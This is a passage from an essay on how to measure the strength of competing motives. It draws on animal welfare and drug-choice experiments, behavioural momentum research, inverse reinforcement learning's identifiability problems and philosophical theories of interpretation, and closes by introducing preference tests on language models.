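It is also unclear whether to measure demand in visits or in minutes. The mink had to work for each visit but could then stay as long as they liked. Suppose a mink makes ten two-minute visits to the pool when the door is light and four five-minute visits when it is heavy. Its visits have fallen by 60 per cent, but it still spends 20 minutes there. Demand looks elastic if we count visits and completely inelastic if we count minutes. In a study by Cooper and Mason that Vinke and colleagues cite, real mink similarly visited less often as access became harder but swam more times on each visit. An animal can combine several swims into one trip more easily than several meals, because it can eat only so much at once. Elasticity based on visits may therefore underrate the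 motive to swim relative to the motive to eat.

*Measuring behavioural priorities in captive animals* recommends using the maximum price because rearranging visits distorts it less than it distorts elasticity. But the test has to include a price that the animals refuse, and the turkeys' test for feed did not.

How hard an animal will work for a resource in a test also depends on whether it can get that resource outside the test. In a closed economy, the animal can get the resource only by doing the work the experimenter requires. In an open economy, it gets some free at other times. A rat that has learned it will get a full meal at six o'clock may stop pressing a lever for pellets at noon when each pellet requires more presses. If all its food comes from the lever, it has to keep pressing. Its demand is then much less elastic, even if it is equally hungry at noon in both cases. The mink in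 the door experiment lived in a closed economy for swimming because they had no other pool. This makes the result more relevant to a farm, where a mink without a pool in its cage will not swim later in the day. But it would be unfair to compare their demand for the pool with another animal's demand for food in an open economy.

### Motives that are already satisfied

Neither the time an agent spends on a motive nor what the agent would give up for it measures the motive's strength once it is satisfied. Someone reading in a warm room spends no time trying to get warm and would not cross the room to switch on a heater, so both measures would rank keeping warm last among her motives. But if the window blew open in January, she would put down her book at once to close it. The formula for shares of time that follows from Atkinson and Birch's theory also predicts that the motive will take no time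 in the warm room, because nothing there instigates it.

A record of activities does not show much of what an animal does to keep a safe body temperature. The animal sweats, shivers or sends less blood to the skin while doing something else. It may also act in advance, as when a mouse builds a nest in the evening and stays warm in it until morning. An observer would probably record those hours as sleep, although staying in the nest serves the motive for warmth as well as the motive for sleep, and the mouse might leave if it were not cold outside.

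We can test whether such a motive lies behind an activity by seeing what the agent does when the motive becomes harder to satisfy. Hansen and Jeppesen considered whether mink use a water bath to keep cool. If so, the mink should have swum more in hot weather, but they did not. Another study that Vinke and colleagues cite found that mink used the bath considerably less on hot days, when they were less active generally. If the mink had been swimming to cool down, a researcher who tested them only in mild weather could have missed that motive.

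The price of one more unit is also a poor measure of what the whole supply is worth. Most people would pay little for another glass of water, but almost anything for the only one they could get. Consumer surplus could in principle measure the value of the whole supply, but the experimenter would have to control all of it and find out how hard the animal would work for the first unit. She can do this with toys by leaving the cage bare. With warmth she would have to make the animal dangerously cold, and with air she could not do it at all. The motives that would kill an animal soonest if unsatisfied are therefore among the hardest to measure with a demand curve.

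An agent may also spend no time on a motive because nothing has ever aroused it. Vinke and colleagues conclude that mink's motivation to use swimming water probably comes from experiencing it and is not innate. Lacking a pool does not consistently change how mink behave if they have never had one. These mink spend no time swimming, just as the woman in the warm room spends no time getting warm. Turning off her heating would soon reveal a strong motive, but leaving the mink without a pool might never produce one.

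Whether the woman's motive to keep warm is weak while she reads depends on the kind of desire we mean. Her occurrent desire for warmth is weak or absent, but her standing desire for it may be stronger than her desire to finish the book, because she is disposed to act on it as soon as the two conflict. The occurrent desire matters for predicting what she will do in the next ten minutes, while the standing one is usually what matters for deciding what to put in a cage. So a keeper should leave a heat lamp in the cage for the winter even if no animal has gone near it since May.

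## What must a choice test control for before it reveals the stronger motive?

Suppose a keeper wants to know whether an animal is hungrier than it is thirsty, so she lets it choose hay or water, but not both. She has to rule out other reasons for its choice before she concludes that the motive behind it is the stronger one. Each condition in this table prevents a particular mistake.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
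|---|---|
| The animal can have only one option | It eats and then drinks. The keeper counts a win for hunger, although the animal gave up nothing. |
| It knows what both options are | It has never drunk from a bucket, so it takes the hay and seems not to be thirsty. |
| It can reach both | A rival is standing by the water, and hay wins by default. |
| Both take the same effort | The water is at the top of a slope, and the animal takes the hay because it is easier to get. |
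| Both come after the same delay | The bucket takes a minute to fill, and hay wins because the animal will not wait. |
| Each is on the left as often as on the right | An animal that always turns left seems to prefer whatever the keeper puts there. |
| Its bodily state is the same on every trial | It is thirsty on half the trials and has just drunk on the others. Hay and water win equally often, so the motives look equal, although one was clearly stronger each time. |
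| It gets what it chooses | The bucket is empty. The animal stops going to it, however thirsty it is. |
| The result repeats | A noise near the water sends the animal to the hay once, and the keeper takes this for hunger. |

Unequal effort can reverse the result of a choice test even if the animal wants the same things as before. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) describes rats that chose between heroin and water sweetened with saccharin. When each required one lever press, the rats chose heroin about 30 per cent of the time. When saccharin required 32 presses and heroin still required one, they chose heroin about 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, out of ten choices, seven for heroin take 7 presses and three for saccharin take 96. The rats were therefore doing over 90 per cent of their work for saccharin, so their shift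 towards heroin doesn't show that they wanted it more than before.

### Saccharin against cocaine

*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) gave rats a choice between saccharin and cocaine. Pressing one lever sent a dose of cocaine into a vein, and pressing the other gave the rat 20 seconds at a spout of water sweetened with saccharin. Both levers withdrew as soon as the rat chose, so it could not have both rewards. Each day began with four trials that offered only one lever at a time, letting the rat try each reward twice. Eight choices followed, with ten minutes between trials. The rats always had ordinary food and water in their home cages.

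The rats showed no preference on the first day, but from the second day they reliably preferred saccharin. Overall, 94 per cent of the animals preferred it, though the rats still chose cocaine on about 16 per cent of trials. The saccharin lever was always on the left, so a side bias could in principle explain the result. However, the rats had shown no such bias on the first day, and 30 other rats came to prefer the cocaine lever when only that lever delivered anything.

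Lenoir and colleagues also tested other explanations for the rats' preference for saccharin over cocaine. Rats preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst did not explain the choice. They still chose saccharin when the researchers raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and lengthened the gaps between trials so that each larger dose had time to wear off. Cocaine took about six seconds to act, while the sweet water arrived within two, so the researchers also delayed the water by up to 18 seconds. The rats then chose it slightly less often but still preferred it. Their preference for saccharin grew stronger when both rewards required eight presses instead of two.

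The rats' history with cocaine made little difference to their choices. Twenty-four rats first learned to prefer the cocaine lever while the other lever delivered nothing, but they soon switched once the other lever delivered saccharin. Another 11 had been able to take cocaine for six hours a day for 18 days, and their daily intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams, an escalation that is a standard sign of addiction in rats. After ten days of choosing between the levers, none of the 11 preferred cocaine.

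These controls make it hard to deny that the rats' motive for sweet water was stronger in this setting. To measure how much stronger, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* increased only the number of lever presses required for sweet water, up to 16 times the number required for cocaine, to find the point at which rats chose the two equally often.

Repeating a test makes its result more reliable, but it may also turn the choice into a habit. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, let rats acquire a preference for saccharin over cocaine and then made saccharin less valuable to them. They tested the rats without delivering either reward, so that the rats could not learn anything new during the test. The rats still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, by as much as before. This suggests that a well-trained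 rat may press for saccharin without wanting it more than cocaine at that moment. But habit cannot explain how the preference arose, and it did not stop Lenoir and colleagues' rats from switching levers when the rewards changed. *Probing the decision-making mechanisms underlying choice between drug and nondrug rewards* adds that researchers have no effective way to make an intravenous drug less valuable to an animal, so they cannot run the same test on a preference for cocaine.

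### Strong motives that lose

If cocaine is all they can get, rats take about 30 doses in the time a choice session lasts. When they could also choose saccharin, they took about three, two of them on trials where cocaine was the only option. A rat in a bare chamber has little else to do, so its 30 doses show that it prefers cocaine to resting, grooming or exploring, but not that nothing could compete with the drug. *Trying to make sense of rodents' drug choice behavior* makes the same criticism of addiction research in general, and concludes that other options can divert the vast majority of rats from continued drug use.

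Separate tests can sometimes predict which of two motives will prevail, provided we test both. We can be misled if we measure one and guess the strength of the other. Before the rats in the heroin experiment had a choice, they worked for each reward on its own. When each reward required one press, they took about 14 doses of heroin or 50 drinks of saccharin. Heroin made up 22 per cent of that total, not far from the 30 per cent of choices in which the rats later picked it. When saccharin required 32 presses, they took only 6 drinks. Heroin then made up 70 per cent of the total, which matches how often the rats chose it under the same press requirements.

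A motive can also look overwhelming because the alternative is unappealing or harder to get. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes monkeys that almost always chose cocaine over food for eight days, although they had no other food and lost 6 to 10 per cent of their weight. Lenoir and colleagues point out that the food in most such experiments was not sweet, and that when it was slightly sweet, it took ten times as much effort to get as the cocaine. This doesn't explain every result, since in one study on equal terms, every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sucrose pellet. Monkeys may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats are, or a dry pellet may be less attractive than a sweet drink.

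### The time between choices

The ten-minute gaps between trials mattered a great deal. *Inflexible habitual decision-making during choice between cocaine and a nondrug alternative* explains that they are meant to keep the cocaine from one choice from influencing the next. In a later experiment, rats again preferred saccharin to cocaine or heroin when they could not choose under the influence of the drug. When the same rats could choose under its influence, they took more of the drug. They chose only the drug if it dulled their enjoyment of sweetness, and some of both if it enhanced that enjoyment.

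Rapid trials don't hold the animal's state fixed, because the animal's own choices change it. A rat that takes cocaine may want sweet water less for the next few minutes, which makes it more likely to take cocaine again. Neither result is wrong, since the spaced trials compare the motives of a sober rat and the rapid ones compare the motives of a rat that may already have taken several doses. The spaced trials are more relevant to whether the rat will start taking cocaine, but they may be of little use for predicting whether it will stop.

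Lenoir and colleagues had tried to test intoxicated rats. They let ten rats take cocaine freely for an hour before the first choice, and the rats still came to prefer saccharin. But the choices were ten minutes apart, and the cocaine dose on offer wears off in about four minutes, so a rat that began by choosing saccharin would probably have been sober for most of the session.

The spacing of trials has a similar effect with other drugs. In *Time to choose*, rats chose between methamphetamine and food on 25 trials per session. They chose the drug far more often when the trials were 20 seconds apart than when they were ten minutes apart. When each reward was offered alone, the rats worked harder for methamphetamine than for food. The size of that difference predicted which rats would choose the drug more often, but how often they chose it still depended heavily on the spacing.

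Longer gaps can also leave the animal with fewer choices, which amounts to cutting its income. In a 1980 experiment by Elsmore and colleagues, which Kearns describes, baboons that could choose every two minutes took about 80 doses of heroin and 80 portions of food a day. When they had to wait 12 minutes between choices, they gave up much of the heroin but hardly any of the food. With so few choices, taking a dose meant giving up food they needed. Scarcity is a less likely explanation for the methamphetamine result, because those rats had 25 choices a session whatever the spacing.

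What an animal can get after the test also affects its choices. When rats had fewer chances to choose between heroin and saccharin, they normally chose saccharin a larger share of the time. But when rats could also have saccharin after the session, the share of their choices that went to heroin rose from about 4 to 40 per cent. By contrast, rats given cocaine after the session chose cocaine more often during it. Kearns suggests that they had learned to associate the taste of saccharin with the cocaine that followed, which made the saccharin less attractive.

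### Company as the alternative

Rats will also give up drugs for the company of another rat. *The positive reinforcing effects of cocaine and opposite-sex social contact* reports that several studies have found "voluntary abstinence" from cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine when rats must choose between the drug and a partner. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes the original study, in which the rats first lived in pairs and learned to press a lever for access to a partner.

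These experiments don't establish that rats always want company more than drugs. Some allowed only 15 choices a session, and Kearns suggests that with more, rats might not have given up heroin entirely. The drug also matters, since rats chose alcohol over company about 80 per cent of the time when both required the same effort.

It is also hard to say which motive a partner satisfies. Zernig, Kummer and Prast (2013), in *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine*, took care to exclude sexual attraction and differences of rank between the animals. Without such precautions, an animal that seems to choose company might be choosing sex. The two options may also serve the same motive. When cocaine becomes harder to get, rats seek more company, and when company becomes harder to get, they take more cocaine. Kearns thinks this may be because both are stimulating. If so, a rat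 that chooses a partner over cocaine may be choosing the better source of stimulation, and its choice would not show that a social motive was stronger than a different one.

### Working for better food

Equal effort is hard to arrange, because the same number of presses may feel like more work to one animal than to another, or to the same animal on a different day. The neuroscientist John Salamone and his colleagues studied this by letting rats either press a lever five times for a pellet they liked or eat ordinary laboratory chow that was freely available. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* reports that trained rats normally get most of their food by pressing and eat only a little chow. After low or moderate doses of drugs that block dopamine receptors, they press much less and eat much more chow. But when both foods are free, the same doses do not change which one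 they prefer.

Salamone concludes that the rats have become more sensitive to the effort of pressing and that their preference for the pellets has not changed. We can check this reasoning with invented numbers. Suppose a pellet is worth 20 to a rat, chow is worth 8, and the effort of each press subtracts 1 from the pellet's value. A pellet that takes five presses is then worth 20 − 5, or 15, so the rat presses. If the drug makes each press subtract 3, the pellet is worth only 20 − 15, or 5, and the rat eats chow. But the rat would also eat chow if each press still subtracted 1 and the pellet's initial value fell to 12, since 12 − 5 is 7. In both cases it would still choose pellets if it didn't have to press for them, because 20 and 12 are both more than 8.

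The free-food test therefore rules out a reversal of the rats' taste, but not a smaller drop in how much they want the pellets. Their increased chow intake is evidence against a general loss of hunger, because we would not expect less hungry rats to eat so much more chow. But not every drug produces this increase. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants*, tetrabenazine, which depletes dopamine, reduced pressing and increased chow intake, while haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, reduced pressing but left chow intake unchanged. The haloperidol result is harder to interpret, because animals that earn fewer pellets and eat no extra chow are eating less overall.

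Making the work harder does not show whether an animal values the reward less or finds the work more burdensome. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, Randall, Pardo and colleagues (2012) used a version of the task in which the number of presses for each pellet kept rising while chow remained free. With the original numbers, a rat should give up when a pellet takes more than 12 presses. It should give up after 6 if either the burden of each press doubles or the value of a pellet falls from 20 to 14. Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010) found a similar ambiguity in *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act to Boost Pursuit*. Cocaine makes rats work harder for rewarding brain stimulation, but the usual methods cannot show whether it makes the reward system respond to weaker stimulation, makes the reward larger, or makes the work seem less burdensome.

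Experiments with raised dopamine give Salamone some support. *Putting desire on a budget* describes mice that lived with a lever for sweet food and a supply of free chow. Mice with more dopamine pressed for longer at a time and kept going when the sweet food took more presses to earn, but they did not get a larger proportion of their food from the lever. So dopamine changed how they worked without changing which food they favoured. On a simple view of effort, though, mice that mind the work less should also have earned more of the sweet food, but these mice instead made fewer separate visits to the lever.

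Whether the motive has weakened depends partly on what we mean by its strength. If we mean its power to make the rat act, a rat that no longer presses for pellets has a weaker motive to do that much work for them, whatever the reason. If we mean how much the rat values the pellets, the motive may be as strong as ever. The same question arises about the depressed father who could not get out of bed for his son's wedding. Someone who wants to help him needs to know whether the effort is the problem or he no longer cares about going, because making the journey easier will do more good in the first case.

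### Choice and persistence

In 1974 the psychologist John Nevin proposed measuring the strength of behaviour by how well it withstands disruption, which he called resistance to change. He trained pigeons to peck a key that gave food 60 times an hour under one signal and 20 times an hour under another, then gave them free food in the breaks between the signals. The birds pecked less under both signals, but the proportional drop was always smaller under the signal with more frequent food. *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* compares this test to putting a load on a concrete wall to find out whether it has steel rods hidden inside.

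More frequent behaviour is not always more resistant to change. In another experiment, pigeons could earn food at the same rate under two signals, but under one of them they also got free food. They pecked more slowly under that signal. However, when the experimenters fed the birds beforehand or stopped the food, pecking declined faster under the other signal and soon became slower than under the signal with free food. Researchers found the same pattern when they used a puzzle book to distract students from a typing task. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, when therapists reward a child for asking for help instead of screaming, the extra rewards can make the screaming less frequent but more persistent.

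In 1997 Nevin and Randolph Grace tested whether resistance to change agrees with preference. Their pigeons pecked one of two white keys to get either a red light or a green one, each with its own average delay before food. This showed which light a bird preferred. In another part of the session, the researchers measured how well the bird's pecking under each light held up when they gave it free food. The birds generally preferred the light with the shorter delay, and their pecking was also more resistant under that light. When a bird's preference was stronger or weaker than the delays predicted, its resistance tended to differ in the same direction (a correlation of 0.52). This is good evidence that the two measures have something in common besides the delays.

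Williams and Bell (2000), in *The uncertain domain of resistance to change*, point to several experiments in which choice and resistance to disruption gave conflicting results. In a procedure that Belke introduced in 1992, pigeons learn about two keys that each give food every 40 seconds on average. One is always next to a richer key, which gives food every 20 seconds, and the other is next to a poorer key, which gives food every 80. When the birds then choose between the two 40-second keys, they prefer the one that was next to the poorer key. But in a later repetition, free food disrupted pecking less at the key that had been next to the richer one. Nevin and Grace replied that the choice was not a fair test, because the birds might only be repeating a habit of quickly leaving the key with the richer neighbour. Later experiments did not settle whether this explanation is right.

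As in most matching experiments, these pigeons worked only for food, so their persistence shows what they had learned to expect under each signal. To compare hunger with thirst, an experimenter would need a disruption that affects both equally. Feeding the animal beforehand would not work because it satisfies hunger directly.

### Whether behaviour has one strength

Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020), in *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, argue that psychologists should stop talking about the strength of behaviour. They compare a student who whispers to a neighbour throughout a lecture with one who shouts out a single answer in four years at university. The shout is louder, but the whispering lasts far longer. Calling one of them stronger is meaningless until we say whether we mean loudness or duration, and then we no longer need the word "strength".

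Some psychologists reply that strength is a hidden factor behind all such measures. Simon and colleagues object that this explanation easily becomes circular, because we infer the factor from the behaviour and then use it to explain the same behaviour. There may also be no common factor. A person might speak often because she has a lot to say and quietly because she is in a library. Simon and colleagues would rather study how animals divide their time among activities, as Baum does.

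The first part of this argument is convincing, since frequency, persistence and choice can give conflicting results. The charge of circularity is weaker when one measure predicts another. Grace and Nevin measured their pigeons' persistence and preferences separately and found that the two usually agreed. A common factor could explain this agreement, though Belke's procedure suggests that it would not explain every case.

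Simon and colleagues also imagine two locomotives standing in a shed. One travels 100,000 miles a year and the other 50,000. We cannot see this difference while they stand still, but we can describe it with a record of their journeys, without supposing that the first has extra mileage hidden inside it. A mechanic needs that record to decide when to replace worn parts. But the first locomotive may travel further only because its owner uses it on a longer route, so we cannot infer from the record which has the more powerful engine.

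## Can behaviour alone fix what an agent wants?

A keeper puts out hay and water every morning for a month, and her animal always goes to the hay. It may be hungrier than it is thirsty. But her record would look the same if the animal didn't know about the water trough behind the wall, had a sore leg that kept it from climbing the step to the trough, or went to the hay out of habit.

Behaviour depends on what an agent wants, what it believes, what it can do, and how it gets from these to an action. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from behavioural science in which any behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. The model counts habits as an automatic kind of motivation. On that view, an animal that goes to the hay out of habit is motivated by the habit rather than by hunger.

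Watching the animal for another month would not help if two hypotheses predict exactly the same record but differ on whether it prefers hay or water. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof. A method that uses only the record must return "hay" equally often whichever hypothesis is true. If it returns "hay" 70 per cent of the time, it will be right at most 30 per cent of the time when the animal prefers water, and no method can guarantee better than 50 per cent accuracy under both hypotheses. The keeper can do better by intervening. She can lead the animal to the trough, take away the step or move the hay.

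### Measuring belief and desire together

Beliefs are harder to control than steps, and a weak belief can look like a weak desire. Suppose the animal values hay at 4 and is sure of getting it. It values water at 10 but thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the trough is full, so going to the trough is worth 3 and it goes to the hay. It would do the same if it were certain of the water but valued it at only 3.

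Frank Ramsey used gambles to measure how much more a person wants one option than another, and in 1926 he showed that gambles can also measure beliefs. Suppose a man would rather go to the seaside than stay at home. We offer him two gambles on an event he doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin toss. The first gives him the seaside on heads and home on tails, and the second reverses this. If he thought heads more likely, he would prefer the first. If he is indifferent between them, he must think heads and tails equally likely.

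We can now use the coin to build a scale. If home is at 0 and the seaside at 1, an outing he likes as much as the coin gamble between them is at 0.5. A second outing, which he likes as much as a coin gamble between the first outing and the seaside, is at 0.75. We then offer him the seaside if a certain horse wins and home if it loses. If he likes this gamble as much as the second outing, his degree of belief that the horse will win is 0.75.

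This works only if the man's choices are consistent, and the difficulty remains that choices between gambles also reflect attitudes to risk. He must also understand the offers. Donald Davidson pointed out that we cannot assume this of a stranger, because we can't know what he takes our words to mean without already knowing a good deal about what he believes.

If we can assume what an agent wants, we can infer what it believes from what it does. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe research on professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game. With some further assumptions, the directions she chooses for her serves then show how likely she thinks each direction is to succeed.

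Even if we know an agent's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In numbers that follow from their example, the system has correctly learned that the usual treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and the alternative for 40 per cent. Its patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier observations. In one, the usual treatment now works for 80 per cent of patients and the alternative for 20 per cent; in the other, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Whether the system switches treatments depends on which model it has learned. If it switches, an observer might wrongly conclude that its goal has changed.

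### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even if we know what an agent believes and that it pursues its ends competently, we may still be unable to tell what it wants. This problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Researchers in this field try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function gives a number for how much each action in each situation is worth to the agent. Researchers usually assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward, counting later rewards for less.

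An invented example shows the difficulty. An animal can stay at home or walk to a pool. At the pool it can drink or stand there, and either way it then returns home. The animal values a reward one step away at 0.9 times the same reward now.

| Action | Rewards for a thirsty animal | Rewards for a keen walker |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the pool | −3 | 4.2 |
| Drink at the pool | 10 | 2 |
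| Stand at the pool | 0 | −8 |

A trip is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 to the thirsty animal and 4.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 6 to the keen walker. At the pool, both value drinking 10 more than standing. They will therefore behave identically, although the thirsty animal puts up with the walk to get the water and the keen walker enjoys the walk.

The thirsty animal's rewards become the walker's if we subtract 8 from the reward for anything the animal does at the pool and add 0.9 × 8 to the reward for any action that leads there. Using any other number in place of 8 would also leave behaviour unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour in one environment fixes rewards only up to changes of this kind, however much data we have. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result beyond finite lists of situations and actions.

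The keeper can tell the two animals apart by changing the environment. If she fences off the pool so that the path only leads back home, the thirsty animal will stay at home, but the walker will keep walking. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few to remove this kind of ambiguity. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if they differ in the right way and the noise in the agent's choices has a known form.

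The observer must also know how heavily the agent discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a small test in which researchers tried to recover one reward function from two agents that discounted differently. Whatever discount rates the researchers assumed, exactly one reward function fitted, up to a constant. About 40 per cent of these functions made large errors on new tasks, so a reward function can be wrong even when it is the only one that fits.

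When researchers cannot change the environment, they can add an assumption about the rewards. For instance, if we assume that staying at home and standing at the pool are both worth 0, only the thirsty animal's rewards fit. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is false, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a similar constraint to pick one reward function from those that fit.

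*IR$^3$* (2026) compares a language model with an earlier version of itself. It assumes that training made the model more likely to give highly rewarded responses, according to an exact formula. The change in how often the model gives each response then fixes the rewards, except for an unknown constant for each prompt. We can therefore say how much more rewarding one answer to a question is than another, but we can't compare the rewards of answers to different questions.

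### The planner and the reward

All these results assume that we know how the agent gets from its rewards to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if we don't. They call an agent's rule for what to do in every situation its policy, and whatever turns its rewards into a policy, including all its biases and mistakes, its planner. We can at best learn the agent's policy by observing it, and we want to split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

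Take an animal that always drinks in the morning and eats in the evening. At least three simple pairs produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Drinks in the morning and eats in the evening, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for drinking in the morning or eating in the evening, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for drinking in the morning or eating in the evening, 0 for anything else |

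The planner that ignores rewards produces the same policy whatever the reward function, so the policy rules out no reward function. The animal might value only being chased by dogs. We can also reverse any pair of planner and reward that fits the policy. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward *R* behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite, −*R*, and perfectly minimises what it wants. Changing the environment does not help, because the policy already covers every situation.

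Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not settle what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Suppose that a sensible pair takes 10,000 characters. A few more lines will run the planner on the reward to give the policy, and a few more will turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. If these lines take 200 characters, each of the three needs at most 10,200. The same reasoning applies to whichever pair is shortest, so the three are always close to the minimum. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so we cannot use simplicity to decide whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it.

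Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the silly ones. A sensible pair has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the pair would have to include the size of this bias for chocolate and for wine. The sensible pair is therefore complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the sensible pair might still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument from reversal does not depend on the conjecture.

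### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that we cannot learn these from observation alone. Readers of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* suggested one that is easy to accept, which is that the planner must be good at getting what the agent wants. One reader had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems enough to reject the view that he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that we can easily exclude absurd cases, but replied that many wrong reward functions would remain, and that adding enough assumptions to exclude them all would amount to specifying the answer by hand.

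Most researchers assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. This assumption can lead to badly wrong conclusions when the mistakes are systematic. For example, a man may resolve every morning to stay sober and drink every night. An observer who allows only for random mistakes will infer that he prefers drinking to staying sober. If she assumes that he gives too much weight to immediate rewards, she may infer the opposite. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such failings into their model of how people decide. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong model of the agent led to large errors in inferring its rewards, and a better model led to smaller ones. They doubt that any model will ever be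 completely right.

Philosophers had already met this problem when they tried to explain how we understand one another. Davidson argued that to interpret a stranger, we must assume that most of his beliefs are true and that his attitudes are largely consistent. Davidson called this the principle of charity. If an interpretation makes someone wrong about nearly everything, we have no reason to think that it describes his beliefs.

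In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out from them what he believes, wants and means. Lewis held that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should make sense of his behaviour and be ones we might have had if we had lived his life. Later he added that we should prefer to attribute ordinary desires. For example, someone who looks after his health probably wants a long life, rather than wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday and, in that case, a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis thought that if two very different interpretations met every constraint we had found, this would show only that there were more constraints to find.

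Lewis's reply is convincing against the reversed pair. An agent that perfectly avoids something has no motive to get it, and this follows from what we mean by a motive, not from observation. The reply is less helpful for the man who drinks every night, because people who understand what a motive is can still disagree about which of his choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

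### Time divided without a ranking

Everyone so far has assumed that the agent has preferences. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) uses "preference" to mean a state inside the animal that represents how valuable an option is, not just a pattern in its choices. Spurrett points out that an animal might have detailed preferences among foods but switch between feeding and other activities without consulting any preferences.

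Sea slugs eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if they didn't release a hormone while laying that stops them from eating. An observer who sees a slug leave its eggs alone therefore cannot conclude that it represents them as less valuable than other food. If the observer put a favourite food beside the eggs, a slug that valued the eggs less would eat the food, but a slug under the influence of the hormone would not.

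We can still say that laying prevails over eating, and the simplest behavioural definition of strength requires only that. But we should not use the hours the slug spends on each to calculate how much more it values laying. Baum's competitive weights would fit those hours, as they fit any division of time, but the slug has not compared the two activities.

If an animal trades one activity off against another, that is a sign that it compares them. Very hungry animals, for example, often accept a risk of predators that well-fed ones avoid. Spurrett thinks that preferences evolved because an animal that can make such trades uses its time and energy better than one with fixed priorities. But even an animal that trades food against safety may not use a single scale for everything it does. Representing values takes effort, so Spurrett expects real animals to make separate comparisons that each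 cover only some of their activities, and to make some urgent responses without comparing anything.

### Looking inside the agent

Evidence from inside an agent can show whether it makes such comparisons. In experiments that Spurrett describes, monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one of them. Before a monkey moved its eyes, the activity of neurons that control eye movements varied with how much juice or water it could expect from each target. Another study found that similar neurons also responded to the value of social rewards. This suggests that the monkeys were comparing different kinds of reward, which their choices alone could not have established.

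Such signals do not directly measure how strong a motive is. Neurons tend to represent amounts relative to a baseline that depends on the other options available, and adding poor options can shrink the represented difference between the good ones. A researcher who compared signals from two choices might therefore mistake a change in the other options for a change in the motive. If strength is a causal power, as Mele holds, a better test would be to alter the signal and see whether the choice changes.

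An agent's stated reasoning is another possible source of evidence about its motives. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) studies agents built on language models and notes that when one agent helps another, it may be acting from altruism, repaying a favour or building an alliance. An observer cannot tell which without access to the agent's reasoning. That reasoning helps only if it reflects what led to the action.

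Even complete knowledge of an agent's workings can leave open what it wants. Armstrong describes a simple machine that keeps pressing one button until someone presses a switch, then keeps pressing another button until someone presses the switch again. The machine may value pressing the first button, with the switch overriding its wishes. It may value pressing the second, with the switch freeing it to do so. Or the switch may change what it values. We know the whole program, and it fits all three descriptions. We would need to choose between them to help the machine, but not to know which button it is more strongly disposed to press at a given moment, since the position of the switch settles that.

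## Language models as a test of the behavioural measures

An animal can choose between options and divide its time among them, but it cannot tell us what it wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do all three. Researchers have therefore begun to give them preference tests like those for animals, and to check whether a model's stated preferences, its choices and its behaviour when left alone are consistent. Models are also convenient to test repeatedly, because they can start each trial with no memory of earlier ones, so one choice cannot satisfy a motive or form a habit that affects the next. And since a model's output is partly random, an experimenter can ask the same question many times and count how often the model picks each option.

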